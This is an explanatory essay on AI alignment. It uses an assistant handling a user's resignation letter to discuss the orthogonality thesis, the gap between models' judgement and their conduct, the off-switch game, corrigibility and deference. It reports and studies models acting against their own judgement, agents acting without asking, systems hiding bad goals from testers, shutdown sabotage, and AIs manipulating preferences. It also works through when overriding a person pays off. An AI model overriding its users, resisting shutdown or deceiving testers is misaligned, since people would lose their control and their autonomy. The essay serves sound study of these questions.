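An adviser doesn't have to do everything it is told. A doctor can refuse to prescribe antibiotics for a cold, and a lawyer can drop a client. Ruth's assistant could decline to write a cruel letter to her manager, as long as it told her so and left her free to write it herself. But it must not hold back a letter and pretend to have sent it.

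Advisers still have power, because they choose which facts to mention and when. An assistant that brought up the nursing course's dropout rate every evening, but never how much the graduates enjoy their work, could keep Ruth at the firm without disobeying her. She would need a way to notice this, perhaps a second opinion from another company's AI. Limiting the assistant to an advisory role also protects her only if she can in practice reject its advice. On Thursday night the assistant should tell her about the promotion, explain why it expects her to regret leaving, and ask whether she would like to wait until morning. If she still wants to send the letter, the assistant should send it.

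## Does knowing what people value make a system act on it?

A system may know a great deal about people and still not act on it. For example, an assistant could recite OpenAI's rule about angry emails word for word and still send Ruth's letter on Thursday night without mentioning the promotion. The case for AI that guides or serves people assumes that the system will act on what it knows about them.

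### Knowing, telling and acting

A system can accurately model what people value without giving them a usable judgement of how good or bad a given outcome would be. It can also give them that judgement without acting on it.

Suppose Ruth's assistant has learned from ten years of her email that she would rather do useful work than earn more. Its makers trained it only to suggest replies, so this knowledge affects the wording of those replies, but nobody can use the assistant to judge whether nursing would suit her.

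The makers then add a way to ask the assistant questions. When a tester asks whether the letter should go out before Ruth hears about the promotion, the assistant says no and explains why. That evening Ruth tells it to clear her drafts folder, and it sends the letter, because sending a draft removes it from the folder. The assistant had judged correctly when asked, but that judgement had no effect on what it did.

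A usable judge of outcomes is close to what value specification requires, since developers could train a system to seek the outcomes the judge rates highly. This is demanding because the judge must be able to rate any outcome. A judge that is reliable about resignation letters might not sensibly rate a world in which people can edit their own emotions.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known reason to expect that a system might know what people value without acting on it is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012 and which a reader raised against Abecassis. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. There are a few exceptions, since a very simple system can't represent a complicated goal, and a system whose goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent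 for long.

The main argument that knowing what people value wouldn't make a system act on it is that planning has two parts. A planner predicts what each action would lead to, then ranks the results by some standard. A satnav can find the fastest way home or, if someone changes a line of its code, the slowest, with the same accurate map. Similarly, a system that could predict exactly what would make Ruth happy could use the prediction to make her happy, to sell her a course or to make her miserable. Better predictions would improve its plan for any of these goals but give it no reason to switch between them. David Hume took a similar view of people, writing that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

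The thesis is about what is possible, so we can infer little from it about what is likely. Developers train an AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful, so its goals may well end up closer to human ones than goals picked at random would be. The thesis rules out only the inference that an AI will be good because it is very intelligent.

The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may be more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit less crime. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and social systems that might explain the pattern. For example, a clever person may avoid crime because she has a career to lose. They add that a machine's ability to achieve its goals is no reason to expect it to be open to moral argument.

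Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, as claims about prime numbers are, have a more serious reply. A superintelligence would discover mathematics that people have missed, so it might also discover ethical truths they have missed, and then pursue what it found to be good. Peter Singer suggested something like this in 2015, arguing that beings who reason better may also be better at taking an impartial view.

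Even if there are moral truths and a superintelligence could find them, this reply works only if judging that something is good would move any sufficiently intelligent being to pursue it, strongly enough to outweigh its other goals. Philosophers call the idea that moral judgement necessarily motivates "internalism". Its critics point to the amoralist, someone who agrees that stealing is wrong but doesn't care.

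Internalists often answer that the amoralist isn't making a real moral judgement, only reporting what other people call wrong. That may defend internalism, but it doesn't support the realist's prediction, because a superintelligence could have the same detached knowledge. It could know which acts people call wrong, and why, and use this only to predict when they would object.

A realist could say instead that such a machine would be irrational, because moral reasons apply to everyone. Perhaps it would be, but it could still design weapons or run companies. The orthogonality thesis concerns skill at prediction and planning, which a being might have without responding to moral reasons. The moral truth might also be unwelcome. If a machine discovered that only the total amount of pleasure matters, and this moved it to act, it might replace people with something that feels more pleasure.

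### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 the question became less abstract, because people could talk to GPT-4, which seemed to understand human values quite well. Writers at MIRI had often illustrated badly specified goals with wishes. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out of it. In a 2017 talk, his colleague Nate Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. GPT-4 rarely made such mistakes.

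Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's writers should conclude that value specification is easier than they had supposed, because GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. He thought GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as human judgement.

Barnett argued that developers could ask a successor to GPT-4 how good an outcome would be and use its answers as a training target. He contrasted this with an AI that merely understood human values, which might lie about them or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them. He accepted that making a system pursue the target was a further, unsolved problem.

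Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger answered that understanding human values had never been the hard part. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. The complexity of human values mattered, he argued, because developers had to get that complexity into the system's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might use them but had never been held back by the lack of them.

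MIRI's earlier writing gives each side some support. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but the formal specification might fit human intentions poorly. That is close to the problem Barnett thought had become easier. But Soares pointed out in the 2023 discussion that he had also written, in his work on value learning, that a machine that understood its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

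Bensinger argued that an AI's preferences are likely to be harder to get right than its beliefs. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which help to correct them, and better reasoning in one subject tends to help in others. Indifference to people has no comparable correction, because it doesn't make a system worse at other subjects, such as astronomy.

A commenter called 1a3orn replied that developers decide what training corrects. If half of a model's training examples reward good conduct, training will penalize bad conduct as much as false beliefs. The feedback can also become more detailed as the model improves. If the model learned never to lie, even to protect someone from Nazis, further training could teach it the exception.

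Bensinger answered that a system with a quite different goal could earn the same rewards if it believed that behaving well would serve that goal. Such a system would be hard to detect with ordinary tests of behaviour, since it would have a reason to pass them. This is the strongest point on MIRI's side, but it shows only that a system can behave well in training and still have bad goals, not how often training produces such systems.

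Another disagreement is about timing. In an earlier essay, Bensinger imagined programmers giving a simple "seed" AI its goal before it understood much. By the time it fully understood human values, it would already be pursuing whatever they had written. An initial instruction to adopt better values later wouldn't help, because the programmers would have to state that correctly too. Language models, by contrast, learn a good deal about people before they become very capable, and developers can draw on that knowledge when they train the models' goals.

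One participant in the discussion doubted that knowing what people value helps much, because a better model of the world makes wrong goals easier to specify too. Suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training produces it. Without any knowledge of people, "do what people value" might take 1,000 bits and "do what earns approval" 990. With good knowledge of people, they might take 20 and 10. In both cases, the wrong goal is about a thousand times as likely as the right one. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether training favours simple goals in this way, but the example illustrates that knowledge of human values helps only if it makes the right goal easier to find relative to wrong ones.

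### Two meanings of "human values"

Another commenter thought that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked what they value or what they would do. His critics often meant what people would endorse after long reflection, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 could describe values in Barnett's sense, and so could a random member of the public. The commenter thought that working out values in the critics' sense would require new concepts and new moral arguments, and would be about as hard as original scientific research.

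Barnett replied that MIRI itself had advised starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks. Such an AI would need to know that "cure cancer" does not mean "kill the patients", but it would not need a complete theory of the good. He thought GPT-4 was substantial progress by that standard.

Soares still disagreed. He thought the difficulty was finding a description of what is good that would still be right when a very powerful system pursued it. He did not think it had ever been working out what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

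A hypothetical example shows why that standard is harder. Suppose a judge wrongly gives top marks to one in every 1,000 undeserving plans. If half of all plans deserve top marks, only about one top-rated plan in 1,000 is a mistake. But if a powerful system is looking for something so unusual that only one plan in 10,000 deserves top marks, the same error rate makes about ten of every eleven top-rated plans mistakes, because there are so many more undeserving plans than deserving ones.

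When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He also warned that this experiment would only loosely test what he cared about, because a model might suggest consulting people's reflective wishes and still be slightly wrong about how they reflect. Small errors of that kind could lead to a very different future.

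A year later, Barnett kept his view but said he had worded it carelessly. He restated it as a claim about behaviour, saying that many people writing about AI safety around 2015 had imagined an AI that would rigidly pursue a flawed goal to its extreme, but that language models usually follow instructions as the user intended. One reviewer called the original post extremely important but badly executed, and said the discussion had made essentially no progress.

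The restated claim is right about most everyday requests, and it weakens any argument that relies on machines taking instructions literally. But it treats having usable judgement and acting on it as one thing, and researchers have since measured them separately.

### Judgement and conduct in tests

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 248 short scenarios to compare what small open models judge right with what they do. In one, a hospital employee has to report a waiting time, and a bonus depends on reporting a better figure than the true one. Each model first read about the employee and said which of several options was right. In a separate conversation, it took the employee's place and chose from the same options. Every scenario had a matching version without the incentive.

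When given an incentive to break a rule, OLMo-3, a model from the research institute Ai2, acted against its own judgement in 19% of selected scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson kept only those where the model's judgement was stable and it broke the rule at least some of the time, so the figure would be lower across all scenarios. The rate was 10% without the incentive and 58% when an operator ordered the model to break the rule. The 10% arose partly because the model reasoned before it judged but had to act at once.

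Reblitz-Richardson then compared five models, answering without reasoning, on 586 scenarios. The gap between acting and judging is the difference in the probability a model gave to the rule-breaking option. The table shows how many percentage points the incentive added to that gap.

| Model | Who did the later training | Added by the incentive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Ai2 | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
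| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| Tulu 3 | Ai2 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 are the most informative pair because both started from the same Llama model. Meta and Ai2 trained it further in different ways, and only Meta's version showed the gap. So a model's initial, general training does not determine whether it acts on its judgement, and later training can make the difference. This counts against the idea that moral knowledge brings moral conduct, but it is also encouraging because developers can change how they train models. However, the effects are small on average, and the study covers no large models.

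Asking the models to think about what was at stake before acting also lowered the probability of breaking the rule, by 35 percentage points for Llama and 8 for OLMo-3, compared with a task of the same length that only restated the situation. OLMo-3 usually hit a length limit before it finished reasoning.

But the models were moving towards the stated rule, which is not always what people value. With the help of other models, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 264 further scenarios in which waiting for a required approval would let someone else suffer a loss that openly departing from the procedure would prevent. GPT-OSS-20B chose to prevent the loss in 140 of 258 usable cases without reasoning, but in only 65 after reasoning. In most of the clear cases, the judgement it stated separately matched the choice it made after reasoning. A system can therefore act on its own judgement and still fail the people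 affected if that judgement is poor.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) examines when an AI agent should check with its user before acting, which is closer to Ruth's question. Its 156 scenarios involve email, files, purchases and similar tasks. In one pair of scenarios, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder. The agent could move a file to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

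Ten models from five families first judged proposed actions, then carried out 48 of the tasks themselves with simulated tools. All ten chose to ask the user less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. In the same way, Ruth's assistant might say that it should ask before sending her letter, then send it without asking.

Part of the difference may come from how the tests put the question. When the models carried out tasks, they did not see the proposed action and had to think of it themselves. Rewording the judgement question alone changed one model's rate of choosing to act by 52.5 percentage points. People did not give a clear standard either, since the three annotators all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

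Pochampally also tested three of the models on cases with explicit rules, and they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. That suggests people can use explicit rules to handle the cases they foresee. If Ruth tells her assistant always to ask before sending anything to her manager, it will probably ask. Rules help less in situations she did not foresee, where the assistant has to work out what she would want.

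People don't always act on their values either. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about their values, followed by everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Each option in a dilemma expressed a different value, such as security or achievement. The correlation between the values they stated and the values they chose was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

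Both figures are low, but part of the human gap is probably noise, since people who saw the same dilemma twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time. The dilemmas also measured hypothetical choices rather than conduct. On average, the models' choices had a 0.99 correlation with the people's. So a model can reproduce the overall pattern of human choices even when its stated values are a poor guide to what it will choose.

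A difference between what a model knows about people and what it does can also be deliberate. *Mind the Gap* suggests that models uphold fairness and safety when they answer for themselves, but take social bonds into account when they predict what people would do. A model might correctly predict that most people would cover for a friend and still refuse to do so itself. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* found that three OpenAI models judged harmless but taboo acts much as people do, though slightly more leniently. These judgements did not match the limits on the models' own behaviour.

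The gap between knowing what people value and acting on it seems to matter most when models work on their own, where *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it widens sharply. In stress tests set in imaginary companies, models that did well on tests of moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or others pressured them. Ruth's assistant can send email, so its actions with her account matter more than how well it discusses ethics.

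### Serving people and steering them

Understanding people better makes a system more effective at whatever it is trying to do with them. If the assistant knows that Ruth gives up on plans when she feels foolish, it can tell her about the promotion without making her feel foolish for misreading the firm. An assistant her employer set up to retain staff could use the same knowledge to embarrass her out of applying for the nursing course.

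Suppose a clumsy assistant can change Ruth's mind one time in twenty, and a perceptive one twelve times in twenty. The extra skill helps Ruth if the assistant's goal is to do what is good for her and it judges that well, but makes the assistant more dangerous if its goal is to win her employer's approval. So as AI gets better at understanding people, a flaw in its goals can do more harm.

Understanding people can also help a system hide such a flaw, as Kumar and Garrabrant warned, because the system may know which answers and actions would reassure its testers. Reblitz-Richardson told OLMo-3 that the scenarios were part of an internal safety evaluation, which barely changed its choices. That is reassuring about a small model, but a system that understood its testers as well as it understood Ruth might realize it was being tested without being told.

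## When does a system do better by overriding a person?

Even if developers give Ruth's assistant the goal of serving her, and it acts on that goal, it could still have a reason to override her. If it thinks she sometimes gives the wrong order, and it is fairly sure what the right one would be, obeying her may leave her worse off on average than ignoring her. In simple cases, we can calculate how sure it has to be for overriding her to be better.

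### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a game between one human and one robot that is considering an action. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but only she knows U.

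If she always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, because she will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. This holds even if the robot is very confident that the action is good. A robot with a fixed goal has no such reason to wait. As Stuart Russell points out, it can't achieve its goal if it is switched off.

The result depends on the person judging well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. Giving the child an off switch would be reckless, because a toddler couldn't tell whether anything was wrong with the driving.

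### A worked case

Suppose Ruth's assistant is considering booking her a place on a weekend nursing course before tonight's deadline. The booking is worth +10 to her with probability p, and −10 otherwise. She knows which it is, but she gives the wrong order with probability e, perhaps because she is tired. Her error rate is the same whether the booking is good or bad.

If the assistant acts alone, the expected value is

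10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If it defers, the booking goes ahead when it is good and she answers correctly, or when it is bad and she answers wrongly. Otherwise nothing happens. The expected value is

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

When p is above one half, acting alone is better than doing nothing, so deferring is the best choice only if it beats acting alone. That happens only when e is below 1 − p.

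| Assistant's confidence that the booking is good (p) | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring if Ruth never errs | Value of deferring if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

The more certain the assistant is, the less reason it has to defer. If it were completely certain, it would do better to act alone even if only one order in a million were wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot certain of what the human wants has reason to defer only if the human never makes mistakes.

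The same threshold determines whether Ruth's answer could change the assistant's decision. Suppose she is wrong 10% of the time and says no. If the assistant was 60% confident that the booking was good, her answer lowers its confidence to 14%, and it drops the plan. If it was 95% confident, her answer lowers its confidence only to 68%, so an assistant that considered only the result would make the booking anyway.

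These calculations use the assistant's own confidence, which may be misplaced. Suppose it is 95% sure about bookings of this kind but right only 60% of the time. With Ruth erring 10% of the time, it expects 9 points from acting alone and 8.5 from deferring, so it acts. It then averages 2 points, when deferring would have averaged 5. Overriding her loses 3 points on average, whereas it would have gained half a point if the 95% were accurate. The assistant should therefore defer if there is more than one chance in seven that it is this overconfident.

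Designers can't solve this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because an assistant that gave every plan a 50% chance would have to ask Ruth about every email. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerated doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more options to choose from.

The worked case also assumes that Ruth is equally likely to err whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more depends on the choice. In their model, she allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and a larger β means a less reliable person. Someone who errs 10% of the time when 10 points are at stake would err about 45% of the time over 1 point, but only about 1% over 20. On that assumption, the assistant should defer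 to Ruth more readily about her career than about her lunch. But big decisions can make people angry or frightened, and Ruth may be a worse judge of her resignation on Thursday night than of her lunch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

More recently, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved a version in which the robot learns a person's preferences from her choices, and she is rational only within the limits of her abilities. In this version, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A single best guess, which many standard machine-learning models produce, is not enough.

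### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, but Ruth hasn't heard about the promotion. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that when each side has private information, it can be best for an AI to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that works on just one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

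| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best by refusing when she has version 1.0 and agreeing when she has 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. It is worth asking about the newer code because that code can crash her computer, while the older code does little harm if it fails.

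The assistant could do better still by telling her which code it has. She would then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. In Ruth's case, one sentence about the promotion might be enough.

The theorem also covers the reverse case, in which an AI that shares a person's goals and already knows everything she knows never needs to defer to her. Understanding people better would bring AI closer to that position. Giving the person more information, or letting her and the AI exchange limited messages, can even make it optimal for the AI to defer less often.

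### The price of obedience

An assistant can learn little about a person from one order, but it may find a pattern in hundreds. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders and can choose whether to follow each one. Every action has features, such as its cost or speed. The human knows how much weight she gives each feature, but she sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot estimates the weights from her past orders, then takes the action that scores best by those estimates.

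Milli and colleagues define a robot's "autonomy advantage" as the average extra value it gains over simply following orders. If the robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of her orders, the advantage is never negative. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. If she does err, it eventually learns how she weighs different considerations and follows only the orders she was right to give. The robot can gain more in the long run when the person is less reliable, but it takes longer to reach that gain because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

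The guarantee fails if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose Ruth's assistant scores jobs only on pay and free time, but she also cares how useful the work is, and gives that three times as much weight as pay or free time.

| | Pay | Free time | Usefulness | Assistant's score | Ruth's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 6 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Nursing | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 33 |

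If the assistant assumes that people like money and free time, no weighting of the two can explain why Ruth wants to be a nurse. It will treat her choice as a mistake, and the more often she repeats it, the less reliable it will judge her to be. By the arithmetic of the worked case, it will see less and less reason to defer to her.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the features people care about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still ended up with the full advantage over always obeying. So designers who are unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

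*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) also considers an AI whose model of human rewards is wrong. Such an AI may treat a shutdown order as evidence about which of its hypotheses about those rewards is right. If every hypothesis is wrong and implies that the AI should carry on, the order gives it no reason to stop.

Milli and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their experiment, and checks whether each one, taken separately, is consistent with its model of the person. If the orders are often inconsistent with it, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. Robots with this test did better when features were missing from the model and no worse when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards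 obedience.

### What a choice can reveal

To use any of these results, an assistant needs an estimate of how often Ruth errs. It can't just count her mistakes, because an order is a mistake only if it doesn't serve what she wants, and the assistant has to infer that too.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't separate what a person wants from her biases by behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the actions that the two produce together. Similarly, someone told only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell whether they are 3 and 4 or −3 and −4.

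More observation of a person's behavior doesn't help an AI work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI can already predict what she would do in every situation, and show that any reward function would still fit her behavior, given a suitable planner (an account of how she turns what she wants into actions). She might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, she might want nothing and act as she does anyway, or she might want the opposite of everything she does and always choose the actions that least achieve it.

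When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Here that makes matters worse, because these three absurd accounts are among the simplest. Even a sensible account has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person wants the reverse and her planner acts as if she wanted the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a choice in a poker game that makes sense under two opposite goals. Alice has a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have concluded that Bob probably lacks the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them.

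Ruth's letter can be read in two similar ways. She may want more useful work and be acting sensibly to get it, or she may want to stay and feel valued, and be acting out of hurt. In the first case her order is correct and the assistant should send the letter, but in the second the order is a mistake.

To decide between them, the assistant would need assumptions about what people want or how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and observation can't supply them. The assistant might assume, for example, that Ruth's judgement is better when she is calm, that a choice based on a false belief is weak evidence of what she wants, or that she is usually sincere when she explains her reasons. Looking at how someone reaches a decision could also help. Alice probably wanted the money if she calculated the odds from the cards, but she may have wanted Bob if she relied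 on his manner. But an observer would also need assumptions to interpret the processes in her brain.

The theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds. Nobody thinks that Ruth wants the opposite of everything she does, and an AI trained on human writing will pick up the assumptions people use to understand one another. These assumptions rule out the absurd accounts but may not settle the difficult cases. Ruth's friends could disagree about whether anger is clouding her judgement or has finally made her honest about the job. Armstrong and Mindermann note that views of what is rational vary between cultures, and that people can describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. *Positive Alignment* makes a similar point about flourishing, arguing that what counts as success is not a purely technical question.

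Reasonable assumptions that are slightly wrong can also lead to large errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour. It proves that for a very wide range of these methods, even the tiniest error about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can in principle produce badly wrong conclusions. But a mistake about how random people's choices are does not affect a common model of human error.

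For example, suppose Ruth would lose 10 points now by going into nursing and gain 1 point every year afterwards. If each year's delay reduces a benefit's value to her by 10%, those future points are worth 9 today, and nursing looks like a mistake. If the reduction is 8%, they are worth 11.5, and nursing looks sensible. Nobody could measure her patience precisely enough to be sure which percentage is right.

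Even the way developers collect data can make people seem irrational. They often train models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may choose differently each time. If Ruth picked nursing five times out of ten, a system might conclude that her orders were wrong half the time. In the worked case, that error rate justifies overriding her whenever the assistant is more than 50% sure. Letting her answer "I can't say" would remove this false evidence that she makes errors.

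In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. It might even change her behaviour so that she perfectly pursued its estimate of her preferences. They call this the "darker side" of the argument about obedience, and add that their mathematics cannot represent her mental integrity or self-determination.

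### Deference that wears off

Uncertainty about what people want gives an AI a reason to defer to them, but the AI becomes less uncertain as it learns. The article *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that MIRI raised the problem in reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, whose approach relies on that uncertainty.

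Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI thinks its true goal is one of three, each equally likely. It scores 100 if it pursues the right one and 0 if it pursues a wrong one. People know which is right, and would score 60 if they switched the AI off and carried on without it. Guessing now would score about 33 on average, so the AI should accept being switched off. But if it could avoid being switched off, watch people until it had worked out the goal, and then score 95, it would do better. The AI therefore has a reason to resist being switched off as soon as it expects to learn the goal, even if it hasn't learned anything yet.

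If the AI would eventually learn the right goal, this might not matter much. But its designers may have given it a set of possible goals that leaves out the right one. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that is determined to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about the colour. It would study people carefully, but nothing they told it about colours would make it doubt the paperclips, and it would have reason to resist anyone who tried to correct that part of its goal.

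The obvious repairs fail, according to *updated deference*. Making the AI believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people would conflict with its reason for deferring, which is that it thinks people will act on the right goal. If they do, their actions are evidence of what that goal is. If designers instead made the AI's uncertainty about the goal impossible to resolve, it would pursue a weighted average of the possible goals, which amounts to having a fixed goal. The article suggests that the AI may need to believe that its own reasoning will go wrong even after it has allowed for that, and calls building in this belief an open problem.

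### Changing the person instead

An AI could also satisfy Ruth's preferences by changing them. It could obey every order and still get its way if it influenced which orders she gave.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied systems that can change what people want. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes the first showing, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. The total is zero after two showings and +100 after three, so a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time converts him, even though he didn't want it to.

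An assistant that serves only a person's original preferences would protect Bob, but this approach can fail in other cases. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet, but he will hate it if his assistant persuades him to become one. An assistant that followed only his original preference would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

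Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences an AI should serve, and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI may turn people into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if they finally approve |
| The person's at the start | People can't change their minds, or may suffer for an old ambition |
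| Those they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better ones |
| The person's at each moment, without altering how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at each moment, counting only immediate effects | The AI may still use clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
| One version chosen as correct, such as an idealised self | Somebody has to choose the version |
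| Every version the person could become | The AI may act only if all of them would be at least as well off |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last option, which they call "unambiguous desirability". An assistant could tell Ruth about the promotion if every version of her would be glad to know. But it couldn't encourage her to become a nurse if that would disappoint a version of her who loved accounts. In Bob's case, the rule allows the system to do nothing at all. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences will change.

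### Keeping the reason to defer

One response is to keep an AI uncertain about what people want. This may be easier than the problem of fully updated deference suggests, because people change. An assistant that knew exactly what Ruth wanted in May could be out of date by December, so it would have reason to ask again. But it would stay uncertain only about possibilities it already recognises. The paperclip maker, for example, could keep checking for new favourite colours forever without considering the possibilities it had missed.

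Another response is to make deference a firm rule that doesn't depend on how well people choose. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five aims for an AI, from highest priority to lowest: defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. Each aim is weighted heavily enough that success at lower aims can't make up for failing at it. In the worked case, overriding Ruth could never gain the assistant more than 20 points, so a bonus of more than 20 for waiting would make it wait every time.

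The assistant's estimate of Ruth's error rate would then have no effect on whether it deferred. If it was rightly 95% confident and she erred 30% of the time, it would still defer and average 6.5, whereas acting alone would average 9. But the rule would also stop the assistant from overriding her because it mistakenly believed she was irrational.

Nayebi also proves that whether an AI accepts human control is independent of whether it does good. An AI can obey people and leave them worse off, or resist them and leave them better off. His design guarantees that people don't lose on average, but only if they switch the AI off whenever that is the better choice on the information they have. This is a demanding assumption, since people make mistakes. He needs it to prove that deference will be good for people, but not to prove that the AI will defer.

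Benavoli and colleagues would give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over other tasks. Training a model to follow this rule is harder than writing it down. They cite experiments from 2025 in which several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers usually intend to take precedence.

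A third response is to count Ruth's own choosing as part of what is good for her, as many theories of wellbeing do. If making the decision herself is worth v, deferring in the worked case is better while

e < 1 − p + v/10.

With v at 2, an assistant that is 95% sure tolerates an error rate of 25% instead of 5%. Even a completely certain assistant tolerates 20%, so learning more about her doesn't remove its reason to defer. This protection weakens as the stakes rise. If the booking could gain or lose her 100 points, the same v would add only 2 percentage points, and the assistant that is 95% sure would override her if she erred more than 7% of the time. It would leave small decisions to her but might take over large ones. To prevent that, designers would need to make the value of choosing rise with the stakes or add a firm rule.

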